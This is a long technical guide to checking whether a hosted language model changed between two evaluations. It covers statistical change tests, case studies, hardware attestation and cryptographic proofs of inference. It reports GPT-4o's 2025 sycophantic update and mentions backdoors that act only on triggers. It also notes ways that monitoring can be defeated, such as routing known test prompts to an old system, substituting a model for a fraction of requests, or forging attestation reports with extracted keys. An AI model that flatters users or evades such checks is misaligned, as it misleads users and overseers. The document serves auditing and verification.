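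Hosts can also differ for legitimate reasons, such as a different default temperature or a penalty on repeated words. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) allowed for this by running the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and flagging a host only if it looked stranger than all of them. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The paper also simulated hosts that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model. With 200 requests, the test caught at least 69% of these hosts in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one of them the test caught almost none.

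When the company gave the two older tests the same allowance for legitimate differences, neither caught any of the 10% substitutions in the main comparison. The company was evaluating its own method against its own adaptations of the older tests, but any checker who tolerates more kinds of legitimate difference will miss more illegitimate ones.

### Comparing a single token

Whole responses cost money and contain a lot of randomness from sampling. Chauvin and colleagues developed *log-probability tracking* to avoid both. The checker sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. After $N$ requests in each month, the measure of difference is

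$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i^{\,\text{March}} - \bar a_i^{\,\text{June}}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens that appeared in either month. A permutation test turns $S$ into a p-value.

One letter is enough because training or compression usually alters all of a model's weights, so the effects show up in almost any output. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models, some with only one extra step of training. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger difference than comparing the original with itself. Guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a short algebra exam 0.878 and the character-matching test 0.670. All the methods performed poorly on LoRA, a form of training that changes the weights much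 less.

The researchers then followed 189 live endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of the 37. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

Many newer endpoints no longer return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called B3IT that gets similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which the two most likely first output tokens are almost exactly tied. Suppose the two tokens have equal scores, and an update then raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of that token goes from 50% to 50.25%, a change too small to notice. At temperature 0.001, it goes from 50%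 to more than 99.99%. If one token had instead led by 2 points before the update, the model would have chosen it every time at the low temperature, both before and after, and the test would have missed the update.

To find border inputs, the checker sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. About three quarters of 131 live endpoints had at least one border input among 2,000 candidates. The checker then collects 50 reference responses to each of five border inputs, and later sends each input three more times. If the endpoint has not changed, a prompt that gave two answers equally often will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, but all five prompts will do so only about once in 1,000 checks.

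B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models. Chauvin and colleagues used it to monitor 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's announced replacement of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

B3IT has two drawbacks for a March–June comparison. Border inputs for one model are hardly more likely than other prompts to work on a different model, so the first group has to find them while the March system is still running. The checker also has to be able to lower the temperature, which OpenAI doesn't allow on its GPT-6 models when reasoning is on.

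| Method | What the checker compares | What the checker needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Characters of whole responses | Text, plus saved responses or the weights | Less than $1 a test |
| Stability Monitor | Embeddings of short responses | Text and saved responses | 800 short requests a check |
| Rank-based uniformity test | How typical each response is of the model | Text and a local copy of the weights | One request per prompt, plus 100 local responses |
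| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token | Token probabilities | $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, for one request an hour |
| B3IT | First token on nearly tied prompts | Text and control of the temperature | $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, for hourly checks |
| Behavioural shift auditing | Scores for one chosen behaviour | Text and a judge | Hundreds of prompts |

### Harmless changes and missed ones

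The most sensitive test is not necessarily the most useful one for a claim about refusals, because it may flag differences like the following, which would do little to explain a four-point fall. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service, the character-matching test found a difference in every trial because the service was leaving out the space at the start of each response, which moved every later character by one position. Once they restored the space, it found a difference in only 21% of trials. Log-probability tracking flagged an endpoint on which the tokens looked different but their probabilities were the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the host split text into tokens. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at the host Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

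Some endpoints vary so much that frequent flags don't point to any particular update. In November 2025, nearly every new sample from DeepInfra's endpoint for the model Kimi K2 differed detectably from the one before, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no change. Leshin and colleagues caution that constant variation in hardware and server load can make it hard to tell a changed endpoint from one that is always somewhat unstable.

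A checker who only wants to know whether the same model is answering can use a less sensitive test. *KBF* (2026) compares a model's most probable answers to factual questions. Changes in deployment alter these answers far less often than they alter sampled text.

The opposite mistake, missing a change that matters, is more serious. A new classifier that acts only on harmful requests doesn't affect the response to "x", so log-probability tracking could run for a year without detecting it, even if it changed the refusal rate by ten points. A clean result from a one-letter prompt is good evidence that nobody retrained or compressed the model, but it provides no evidence about the filters around it.

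Even ordinary prompts differ in which changes they detect. In the 2024 tests of Llama endpoints, three of the eleven that failed had passed on Wikipedia prompts and failed only on coding or conversation prompts. Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia and conversation prompts but failed on code. An auditor who used only one of these prompt sets would have passed some hosts that failed on another.

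The size of a detected difference doesn't show how much the behaviour changed either. On the coding prompts, *Model Equality Testing* found that the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the change in accuracy. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both got nearly everything wrong in different ways.

### Prompts that reach the relevant layer

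A test for changes that could affect refusals has to include prompts that the refusal machinery acts on. For the 92% claim, the first group could write extra harmful requests by the same rule as the original 500 and keep them out of the published rate. These would pass through the same classifiers as the original requests, but a difference in the responses to them would be separate evidence about the system. A smaller set of neutral prompts helps locate the change. If responses to the harmful requests differ between March and June but responses to the neutral prompts don't, a new filter or system prompt is a more likely cause than new weights.

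Using varied prompts matters more for detecting a change to filters than a change to weights. Suppose a new classifier blocks 2% of the harmful requests that the model used to answer. A set of 25 such requests has only a 40% chance of including at least one that is now blocked, and repeating each prompt doesn't raise that chance. A set of 150 has a 95% chance.

It also helps to include borderline requests, which the model refused about half the time in March. By the softmax formula, an update that raises the score for refusing by 0.2 at temperature 1 moves such a request from 50% refusals to 55%. A request that the model already refused 98% of the time moves only to 98.4%, and the checker would need roughly 13 times as many responses to detect the same update from requests like that. Some requests will look evenly balanced after five responses only by luck, so the first group should choose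 the borderline requests with one batch of responses and use a fresh batch as the baseline, as B3IT does. The results will show whether something changed, but not how much the overall refusal rate moved, because borderline requests exaggerate small changes.

Other claims depend on other layers:

| Claim | Prompts to include in the change test |
|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | New harmful requests from the same categories, some of them borderline |
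| Refusal of harmless requests | Harmless requests with alarming words, which a stricter filter might block |
| Calibration | Factual questions at several levels of difficulty, with the original request for a confidence figure |
| Success of a jailbreak | The attack applied to requests outside the original set |
| Behaviour with web search or long documents | Requests that call the search tool or include a long document |

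The June group should keep the March settings, account type and order of requests, and send the harmful ones at the same pace. A faster run could trigger extra checks on the account and produce different results even if the endpoint has not changed. A provider that knows the test prompts can defeat any of these tests by routing those prompts to the old system.

### Testing one behaviour

The checker can also ignore the wording of responses and compare only the behaviour in the claim. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, call this *behavioural shift auditing*. A judge gives every response a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and the test compares the distribution of scores before and after. The checker sets a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the test looks for evidence that

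$$D\big(\text{scores in March},\ \text{scores in June}\big) > \epsilon,$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance between the two distributions. Moving to new chips would not set off this test unless it also changed the scores by more than the tolerance.

The researchers tested the method on toxicity. They took three open models, gradually trained away their safety behaviour, and compared each stage with the original. With the tolerance at zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test caught almost 80% of even the mildest alterations to Llama 3 8B. They also trained the same model on five groups of ordinary tasks and set the tolerance at the difference that changing the sampling settings makes. The test flagged all five versions. The version trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic, even more toxic than a comparison model trained to refuse less. A checker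 who reads in a changelog that a provider has improved a model's coding therefore can't assume that its safety behaviour is unchanged.

For the 92% claim, this comparison nearly repeats the disputed measurement, but it isn't circular if the first group saved its responses. The June group can then use the same judge to label both months' responses, which rules out a difference in labelling. The comparison still can't rule out a mistake in how the first group sent its requests, because the saved responses would reflect that mistake.

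The method also misses changes that rarely affect the model's output. A backdoor, for example, alters a model's behaviour only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, which a random sample of prompts is unlikely to include.

### Testing every hour

At the 5% level, a single comparison between March and June will flag one in 20 unchanged systems as changed. Suppose the June group thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of a change, and its test catches 77% of changes of the relevant kind. A flag would raise that chance to 87%, and no flag would lower it to 9%.

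Continuous monitoring is much harder to interpret. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so hourly tests at the 5% level on a system that never changes will produce about

$$8{,}760 \times 0.05 = 438$$

false alarms. If the tests are independent, the first will probably come within a day, since the chance of at least one in 24 tests is 71%. Chauvin and colleagues watched their 189 endpoints for a combined 42.8 years. At the 5% level they could have expected around 18,700 false alarms, which would have buried the 37 changes they reported.

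One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each hourly test then has to reach a p-value of about 0.0000057. With ten responses on each side, the smallest p-value the permutation test can produce is about twice that threshold, so the monitor would never flag anything, even if a completely different model replaced the original. The checker would need at least 11 responses on each side, and many more to detect a subtle change.

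Chauvin and colleagues used their own, stricter rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24, and they reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. This rule suits a sudden switch, but a provider that introduced a new model gradually over several weeks might never trigger it, because each day's responses would be much like those of the day before. A checker who wants to compare June with March should keep the March responses as a fixed baseline.

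B3IT's monitoring instead counted a change only if the responses differed from the reference for at least four days, after at least four days in which they had not differed. This rule excludes brief accidental differences, but also brief real changes, such as a fault that the provider repairs over a weekend.

*Testing by betting* lets a checker look at the results as often as they like. Richter and colleagues start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet on each new prompt that the behaviour has changed. They set up the bets so that the stake can't grow on average if nothing has changed. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the checker looks. Reaching 20 therefore counts as a detection at the 5% level.

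The paired refusals from the opening case show how this works. Suppose the checker multiplies the stake by 1.4 for every prompt that the model refused in March and answered in June, multiplies it by 0.6 for every change the other way, and leaves it alone otherwise. If both kinds of change are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1. With 30 changes towards answering and 10 towards refusing, the stake becomes

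$$1.4^{30} \times 0.6^{10} \approx 146.$$

This is well past 20, so the checker could have stopped before the last prompt. In the published method, a small neural network uses earlier results to set the size of each bet, and a tolerance above zero reduces every payout slightly so that the bets don't profit from small changes. In tests on unchanged models, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

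Stability Monitor uses a related technique to combine the p-values from successive checks. It compares each new sample with the same baseline until it reports a change, so an unusual baseline can make every later sample look suspicious. Collecting a larger baseline over several days reduces this risk.

### Steady outputs and changing fingerprints at OpenAI

Two sets of observations of OpenAI's models seem to conflict. During 2025, log-probability tracking followed 19 OpenAI endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and flagged no changes. In the spring of 2026, the survey by Ristea and Mavroudis found between 37 and 223 backend fingerprints for each of six OpenAI model names. One snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, appears in both sets. Tracking flagged no changes in it from June to December 2025, and the survey later found 129 fingerprints for it in two months.

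Since the periods don't overlap, OpenAI may have changed its systems more often in 2026. But both results could also be true of the same system at the same time, since the fingerprint can change without the answers changing. The alarm rule also compares each endpoint with its own recent variation. If requests rotate among slightly different servers, the rotation counts as normal variation, and only a much larger shift will trigger the alarm.

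The period without a detected change is also too short to rule out occasional changes. If changes large enough to trigger the rule arrive at a steady rate, seeing none in 6.9 years gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.43 a year for each endpoint, or roughly one every two years and four months. The average over all the endpoints in the study was 0.86 a year. The method can detect at least some changes to OpenAI's models, since it flagged one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure during the same period.

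*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it recorded both fingerprints and outputs. OpenAI returned 19 different fingerprints in one day of testing. Pairs of responses with the same fingerprint had an agreement score of 0.854, and pairs with different fingerprints had a score of 0.884, so the fingerprint didn't help predict whether the output would be the same. In another test, the researchers sent 100 identical requests in two separate periods. Of these, 22 produced a different ranking even though all the visible metadata matched. The fingerprint field was empty both times. The study attributes such differences to ordinary serving noise from changing batch sizes, not to an update.

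Even if the 2025 tracking had continued through June 2026, it wouldn't establish whether the endpoint behind the 92% claim had changed. It would make new weights a less likely cause of the fall to 88%, but OpenAI could have replaced a safety classifier without affecting the responses to "x".

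## Working out why two results disagree

The second group's 88% has four possible explanations:

- The claim was wrong. Even in March, the model didn't refuse 92% of the requests by the first group's own definition, perhaps because of a bug in the group's code.
- The method differs. The two groups used different settings, judges or rules, so they measured different things.
- The system changed between March and June.
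- None of these is true, and the gap is due to chance.

Two results can also disagree for several reasons at once. A stricter judge might account for one point of the gap and a new classifier for the other three.

### Five checks, cheapest first

| Check | What the second group does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | Has one judge label the saved responses from both months | If the gap closes, the judges differed. If people reread the March responses and don't find 92%, the claim was wrong |
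| Open-weight control | Runs its own code on a downloadable model that the first group also tested | If the control's refusal rate has moved too, the method differs |
| More samples | Repeats the June measurement with more responses | If the gap shrinks to within the tolerance, it was probably chance |
| Change test | Compares new outputs with the March baseline | If they differ, the system has probably changed |
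| Older snapshot | Repeats the measurement on the March version | If that version still refuses 92% and the current one 88%, the system changed |

Rescoring comes first because it requires no new requests to the provider. A change test can require very few, but only if somebody collected a baseline in March. Re-measuring an older snapshot takes as many requests as the original evaluation and is often impossible.

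An older snapshot is most useful when the first group used an alias that now points to a newer version. It restores only the weights, since the provider will probably run the old and new versions behind the same current classifiers. If both versions now refuse 88% of prompts, a new classifier could explain the disagreement, or the first group's result could have been wrong.

### The open-weight control

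Suppose that in March the first group also sent its 500 prompts to an open-weight model, which refused 81% of them, and published the hash of the weights. In June the second group downloads the same file, checks the hash and runs the prompts with its own code. The control's weights can't have changed. If the second group also gets 81%, its procedure reproduces the first group's result on at least one model. If it gets 77%, something in its procedure lowered the control's rate by four points, which is as large as the disputed gap:

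$$(88 - 92) - (77 - 81) = 0.$$

The subtraction assumes that the difference in method affects both models equally, which may be false because a judge can misread one model's style of refusal and not another's. The control's refusal rate must also be far enough from 0% and 100% to rise or fall. The first group should therefore choose a control that refuses about as often as the hosted model and in a similar style.

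If the first group ran no control but published its code, the second group can run both sets of code on the same open-weight model in June. Neither version of the check covers settings that exist only on the provider's side, such as fallbacks or reasoning effort, so the groups still have to compare those from the record.

Differences in method can be hard to spot from a written description. Anthropic ran the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model, tasks and testing code, changing only the computing resources available for each task. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strictest limits to 0.5% with no limits, and the model's success rate rose. Two groups could easily publish identical prompts and settings without mentioning the computing resources they used.

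### More samples

In January 2026, some Hacker News users took a tracker's results as evidence that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was getting worse. A co-author of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, replied that the tracker seemed to run 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. If a model solves 55% of its tasks, chance can move a daily score based on 50 results by up to about 14 points either way. Running 300 tasks five times gives 1,500 results and reduces this to about 2.5 points.

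In the same discussion, a member of the Claude Code team wrote that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the tool on 26 January and removed it on the 28th. The system had changed, but a two-day fault would have been hard to distinguish from noise with a tracker of that size.

### How likely is it that the claim was wrong?

The second group can combine these checks with Bayes' rule. As an example with invented figures, suppose that before the re-check it gives a 10% chance that the claim is wrong, 15% that the methods differ, 25% that the system has changed, and 50% that none of these is true. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that at most one of the three explanations is true. It expects a re-check to fail 80% of the time if the claim is wrong, 50% if the methods differ or the system has changed, and 5% by chance if none of them is true.

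Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of a failed re-check gives 0.080, 0.075, 0.125 and 0.025, which add up to 0.305. The probability that the claim was wrong is therefore

$$\frac{0.080}{0.305} \approx 26\%.$$

So after the failed re-check, a changed system is still a likelier explanation than a wrong claim.

Now the group runs a change test that catches 90% of relevant changes and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. It comes out clean. That would happen 10% of the time if the system had changed and 95% of the time otherwise, so the group multiplies the "changed" figure by 0.10 and the others by 0.95:

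$$\frac{0.080 \times 0.95}{0.076 + 0.07125 + 0.0125 + 0.02375} \approx 41\%.$$

A control with the same error rates also detects no problem. The group now multiplies the "method" figure by 0.10 and the others by 0.95, and the probability that the claim was wrong rises to 63%.

| Explanation | Before the re-check | After it fails | After a clean change test | After a clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
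| The claim was wrong | 10% | 26% | 41% | 63% |
| The method differs | 15% | 25% | 39% | 6% |
| The system changed | 25% | 41% | 7% | 10% |
| Chance | 50% | 8% | 13% | 20% |

Neither check examined the claim itself. Each made a rival explanation less likely, which made the remaining explanations, including chance, more likely. More samples would help distinguish chance from a real cause. If the gap has a real cause, a larger repeat might fail 95% of the time, compared with 5% if it doesn't. With those rates, a second failure would raise the 63% to 78%.

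The starting probabilities are a matter of judgment, so the group should try several:

| Wrong, method, changed, none | When this might apply | After a failed re-check | After a clean change test | After a clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 15, 25, 50 | The example above | 26% | 41% | 63% |
| 10, 15, 50, 25 | The provider has announced an update | 19% | 41% | 63% |
| 10, 30, 25, 35 | The first group published little about its method | 21% | 31% | 63% |
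| 5, 15, 25, 55 | A careful team saved and double-checked its responses | 15% | 26% | 45% |
| 30, 15, 25, 30 | A small test produced a surprising claim | 53% | 70% | 87% |

Once both checks have found nothing, people's conclusions still depend on how trustworthy they thought the first group was, but very little on how often they think providers change their models or methods differ.

The quality of the checks matters at least as much. If the change test sends only the letter "x" and the most likely change is a new safety classifier, the test might catch 10% of relevant changes instead of 90%. Finding no change would then raise the 26% only to 27%. A positive result from the test that catches 90% would make a change 93% likely and a wrong claim 3% likely, but only if harmless changes, such as a move to new chips, rarely trigger it.

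### GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both snapshots at once, so anyone could send the same prompts to each. The dispute was therefore about what the measurements meant, not whether the system had changed.

In one test, GPT-4 had to solve 50 programming problems and return only code. The share of responses that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Many June responses failed because they had formatting marks around the code. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same responses with everything except the code removed, the June score rose to 70%, while the March score stayed at 52%. The original fall is far too large to be chance. The rise from March to June after rescoring, from 26 problems to 35, is less certain (p ≈ 0.06, treating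 the two sets of results as independent). GPT-4 had become worse at following the instruction to return only code, but there is no sign that it had become worse at programming.

In another test, models had to say whether numbers were prime, and the first version of the study used only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that a model could therefore score 100% by always answering yes. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The revised study used 500 of each, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The study's breakdown of the June answers implies that the model was right about 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes, so changing the mix of the two could have produced almost any score.

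The two teams also seem to disagree about March. Narayanan and Kapoor considered all the snapshots equally bad at the task, whereas Chen and colleagues' 84.0% is well above guessing. This is probably because the teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that the models couldn't take shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 95% of composites have a factor below 30. A model that finds easy factors and otherwise answers "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

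Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers varied by chance. GPT-3.5 answered 27% of opinion-survey questions differently in June than in March, but when they ran the same snapshot twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June.

The result closest to the 92% claim concerned 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. Its refusals also shrank from a paragraph of explanation to a single sentence, but the researchers labelled the responses by hand, so this is unlikely to have distorted the scores. They guessed that OpenAI had added a stronger safety layer. Outsiders could establish that the two snapshots behaved differently and could use the released prompts and responses to find out which conclusions depended on the scoring, but they could not tell whether new weights or a new filter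 had caused the extra refusals.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

No such comparison was available when GPT-4o became sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The name "GPT-4o" therefore referred to at least three configurations in under a week: the old model, the new one, and the new one with a different system prompt.

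While OpenAI was rolling back a GPT-4o update in April 2025, different customers had different configurations for a time. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reproduces a 29 April post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users but not for paid ones.

OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its tests had looked good, but none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy. An outsider who had asked ChatGPT the same personal questions every day and saved the answers could have shown by the weekend that its behaviour had changed. Outsiders without such a baseline could show only that the model was flattering people now.

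Dated versions of GPT-4o in OpenAI's API would have been a useful control for the questions and the judge. If a dated version scored as it had before while ChatGPT scored worse, the drop probably didn't come from the method. The dated versions couldn't have stood in for the older ChatGPT model, because ChatGPT ran a custom version of GPT-4o (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). Only OpenAI could trace the change in ChatGPT to the model's training.

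### Anthropic's faults in 2025

Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 would have been harder to detect with a refusal test. In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. If those servers had refused 10 percentage points less often than the right ones, the overall refusal rate would have fallen from 92% to 90.4%. A checker would have needed about 4,900 responses from before the fault and another 4,900 from that hour to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

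Comparing hosts would have been more promising. Anthropic reports that misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, and that the other two faults didn't affect outside platforms. An outsider who ran the same coding tasks through Anthropic's own API and through Vertex AI in late August might have found worse results only on Anthropic's API. That would have suggested a fault in Anthropic's servers rather than new weights, a problem with the outsider's method or chance.

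One fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, so a single saved response was good evidence that something had gone wrong. But that response wouldn't have explained a fall in quality elsewhere, because the faults overlapped and each produced different symptoms on different platforms. Users' complaints looked contradictory, and at first Anthropic found them hard to tell from the usual mix of feedback.

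### Grok's system prompts in 2025

In three incidents in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the incidents to rogue employees or bad updates.

Grok's replies on X are public and dated, so outsiders could compare its replies to similar questions before and after a suspected change. This gave them something close to a baseline, though the questions were not a fixed set. Putting the same questions to Grok through xAI's API would have helped to locate the cause. If only the replies on X had changed, the fault probably lay in something specific to X, such as the system prompt or the posts Grok was reading, rather than in the weights. Outsiders could not have told from the replies whether someone had altered the prompt without permission or the company had approved a bad one.

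### Claude Code in 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Dates | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour |
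| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Users of three recent models |

The blog rentierdigital.xyz reports that a director at the chip maker AMD audited 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions. Between January and March, the median length of the model's visible thinking fell from 2,200 characters to 600, and the number of files it read before editing one fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

The thinking figure is weaker evidence than the drop in files read. In reply to a log analysis of this kind, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, said that a February update had hidden the model's thinking from the display without affecting the thinking itself. A log could therefore show less thinking even if the model was thinking as much as before. The display change can't explain why the model read fewer files, but the tasks may also have changed over the three months, since these were ordinary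 working sessions.

A fixed set of tasks would have removed that doubt. To separate the causes while the problem was going on, outsiders could have run the tasks in Claude Code and on the API, which was unaffected, and compared the results. They could also have set the reasoning effort back to high by hand. If the results had then recovered, they would have known that the new default was responsible.

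Most tests would have missed the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, because a benchmark that starts a new session for every task never leaves one idle for an hour. Anthropic had trouble reproducing it too, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered. The instruction to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. An outsider whose test found no change in mid-April might reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that the complaints were mistaken.

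## What providers and regulators can add

Outsiders could not confirm in any of these cases which weights, prompt and classifiers were used to answer a particular request. Providers can supply evidence of this, and regulators can require them to. Such evidence matters most when a provider wants to hide a change. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a host that secretly used a compressed version of the promised model for some of its answers. When only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test from *Model Equality Testing* detected the substitution no better than chance.

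### Attestation step by step

Attestation relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a feature of some processors that protects a running program from the rest of the computer, including whoever operates it. For the 92% claim, it would work like this:

1. In March the provider starts its server inside the trusted environment. As the software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, called a *measurement*.
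2. The server hashes the weights as it loads them and adds this hash to a report.
3. The chip signs the report with a secret key built into the hardware.
4. The first group checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and publishes the report with its result.
5. The server signs each response with a key that the report links to this configuration.
6. In June the second group gets a new report and compares its hashes with those from March.

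*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes such an arrangement for a server with public code and secret weights. The checker can build the server from source, confirm the measurement, and then trust the server's hash of the weights. The hash doesn't show how the model behaves, which Imamura regards as the main gap in ordinary attestation. For a re-check, though, the second group mostly needs to know whether the hash has changed since March.

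How much a matching report proves depends on what the provider put inside the trusted environment:

| Layer | When attestation covers it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The measured server hashes them | Little, if the server's code is public |
| System prompt | It is among the measured files | Text that another service adds before the request arrives |
| Classifiers | They run inside the trusted environment | A separate service that blocks the request first |
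| Retrieval and tools | The code that calls them is measured | The documents and search results that come back |
| Sampling settings and serving software | They are part of the measured software | Files that the server loads later, unless the system logs them too |
| Routing | Every response carries a signature | Why the request went to that server |

The classifiers matter most for refusals. If a provider ran them on separate machines, it could replace one without changing the report on the model's server. The second group would then have cryptographic evidence that "the system" hadn't changed, even though its refusal rate had. An attestation report therefore needs to list the layers it covers, and that list must include the classifiers if the report is used to support a claim about refusals.

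### Trust and cost

Cai and colleagues write that attestation shifts trust from the provider's honesty to the chip maker's integrity. The checker also has to trust whoever has physical access to the machines. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, which extracts the signing keys from current hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with those keys can forge reports. A provider that runs its own data centre has physical access and may have a motive to forge reports, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud company, host the machines that issue certificates. A cloud company that also develops the model would not be neutral.

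A certificate can also expire for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. When the chip maker discovers a vulnerability, it revokes the affected version of its firmware, and certificates issued under that version stop passing verification. Somebody then has to repeat the certified test on updated hardware, which is possible only if the provider still has the model.

Attestation slows models down only a little. On one NVIDIA H100 chip running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Cai and colleagues measured a 15% loss of throughput with one request at a time, but less than 3% with 64 at once, which is closer to how providers work. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model of that size and close to zero for one with 70 billion parameters. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026)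 found a loss of 1–3% on newer chips with well-configured software and 30–40% with standard software. They work for a company in this business, but each comparison used the same machine and changed only the protection. They did not measure attestation or traffic between machines, the latter of which they describe as a harder case.

Ristea and Mavroudis think the larger obstacles are the engineering work and the key management system that AI services would have to build. Attestation also needs the provider's cooperation, so researchers can't use it if the provider isn't interested.

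### Proving the calculation instead

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that fixes them without disclosing them. With each response it then supplies a proof that

$$y = F(W, x, s),$$

where $y$ is the response, $W$ the committed weights, $x$ the prompt and $s$ a random seed that the provider didn't choose. In a *zero-knowledge* proof, the checker learns nothing about $W$ beyond the truth of this statement.

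Checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Suppose a server claims that $AB = C$ for three matrices with $n$ rows and columns. Multiplying $A$ by $B$ in the ordinary way takes about $n^3$ multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random vector $v$ and test whether

$$A(Bv) = Cv,$$

which takes about $3n^2$. For $n = 5{,}000$ that is 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. If the arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Proof systems for language models need more elaborate mathematics, because the checker doesn't have the weights and a model does more than multiply matrices, but they also use random challenges to avoid repeating the whole calculation.

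The best-known early system is zkLLM, published in 2024. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. *DiFR* also repeats an estimate from the paper on TOPLOC, a lighter method, that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proves a whole sequence at once, so the estimate is a poor guide to what is now possible.

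Among the other systems in the table, *ZKTorch* (2025) converts many kinds of model into proofs and runs on ordinary processors. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, hides the weights and handles a much larger model than the rest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives up a full proof for speed.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Reported by |
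|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| ZKTorch | GPT-2, 117 million | 599 seconds | Not given | 12 seconds | *ZKTorch* |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion (16 billion used per token) | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Not given | Solberg |
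| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 seconds | Solberg |
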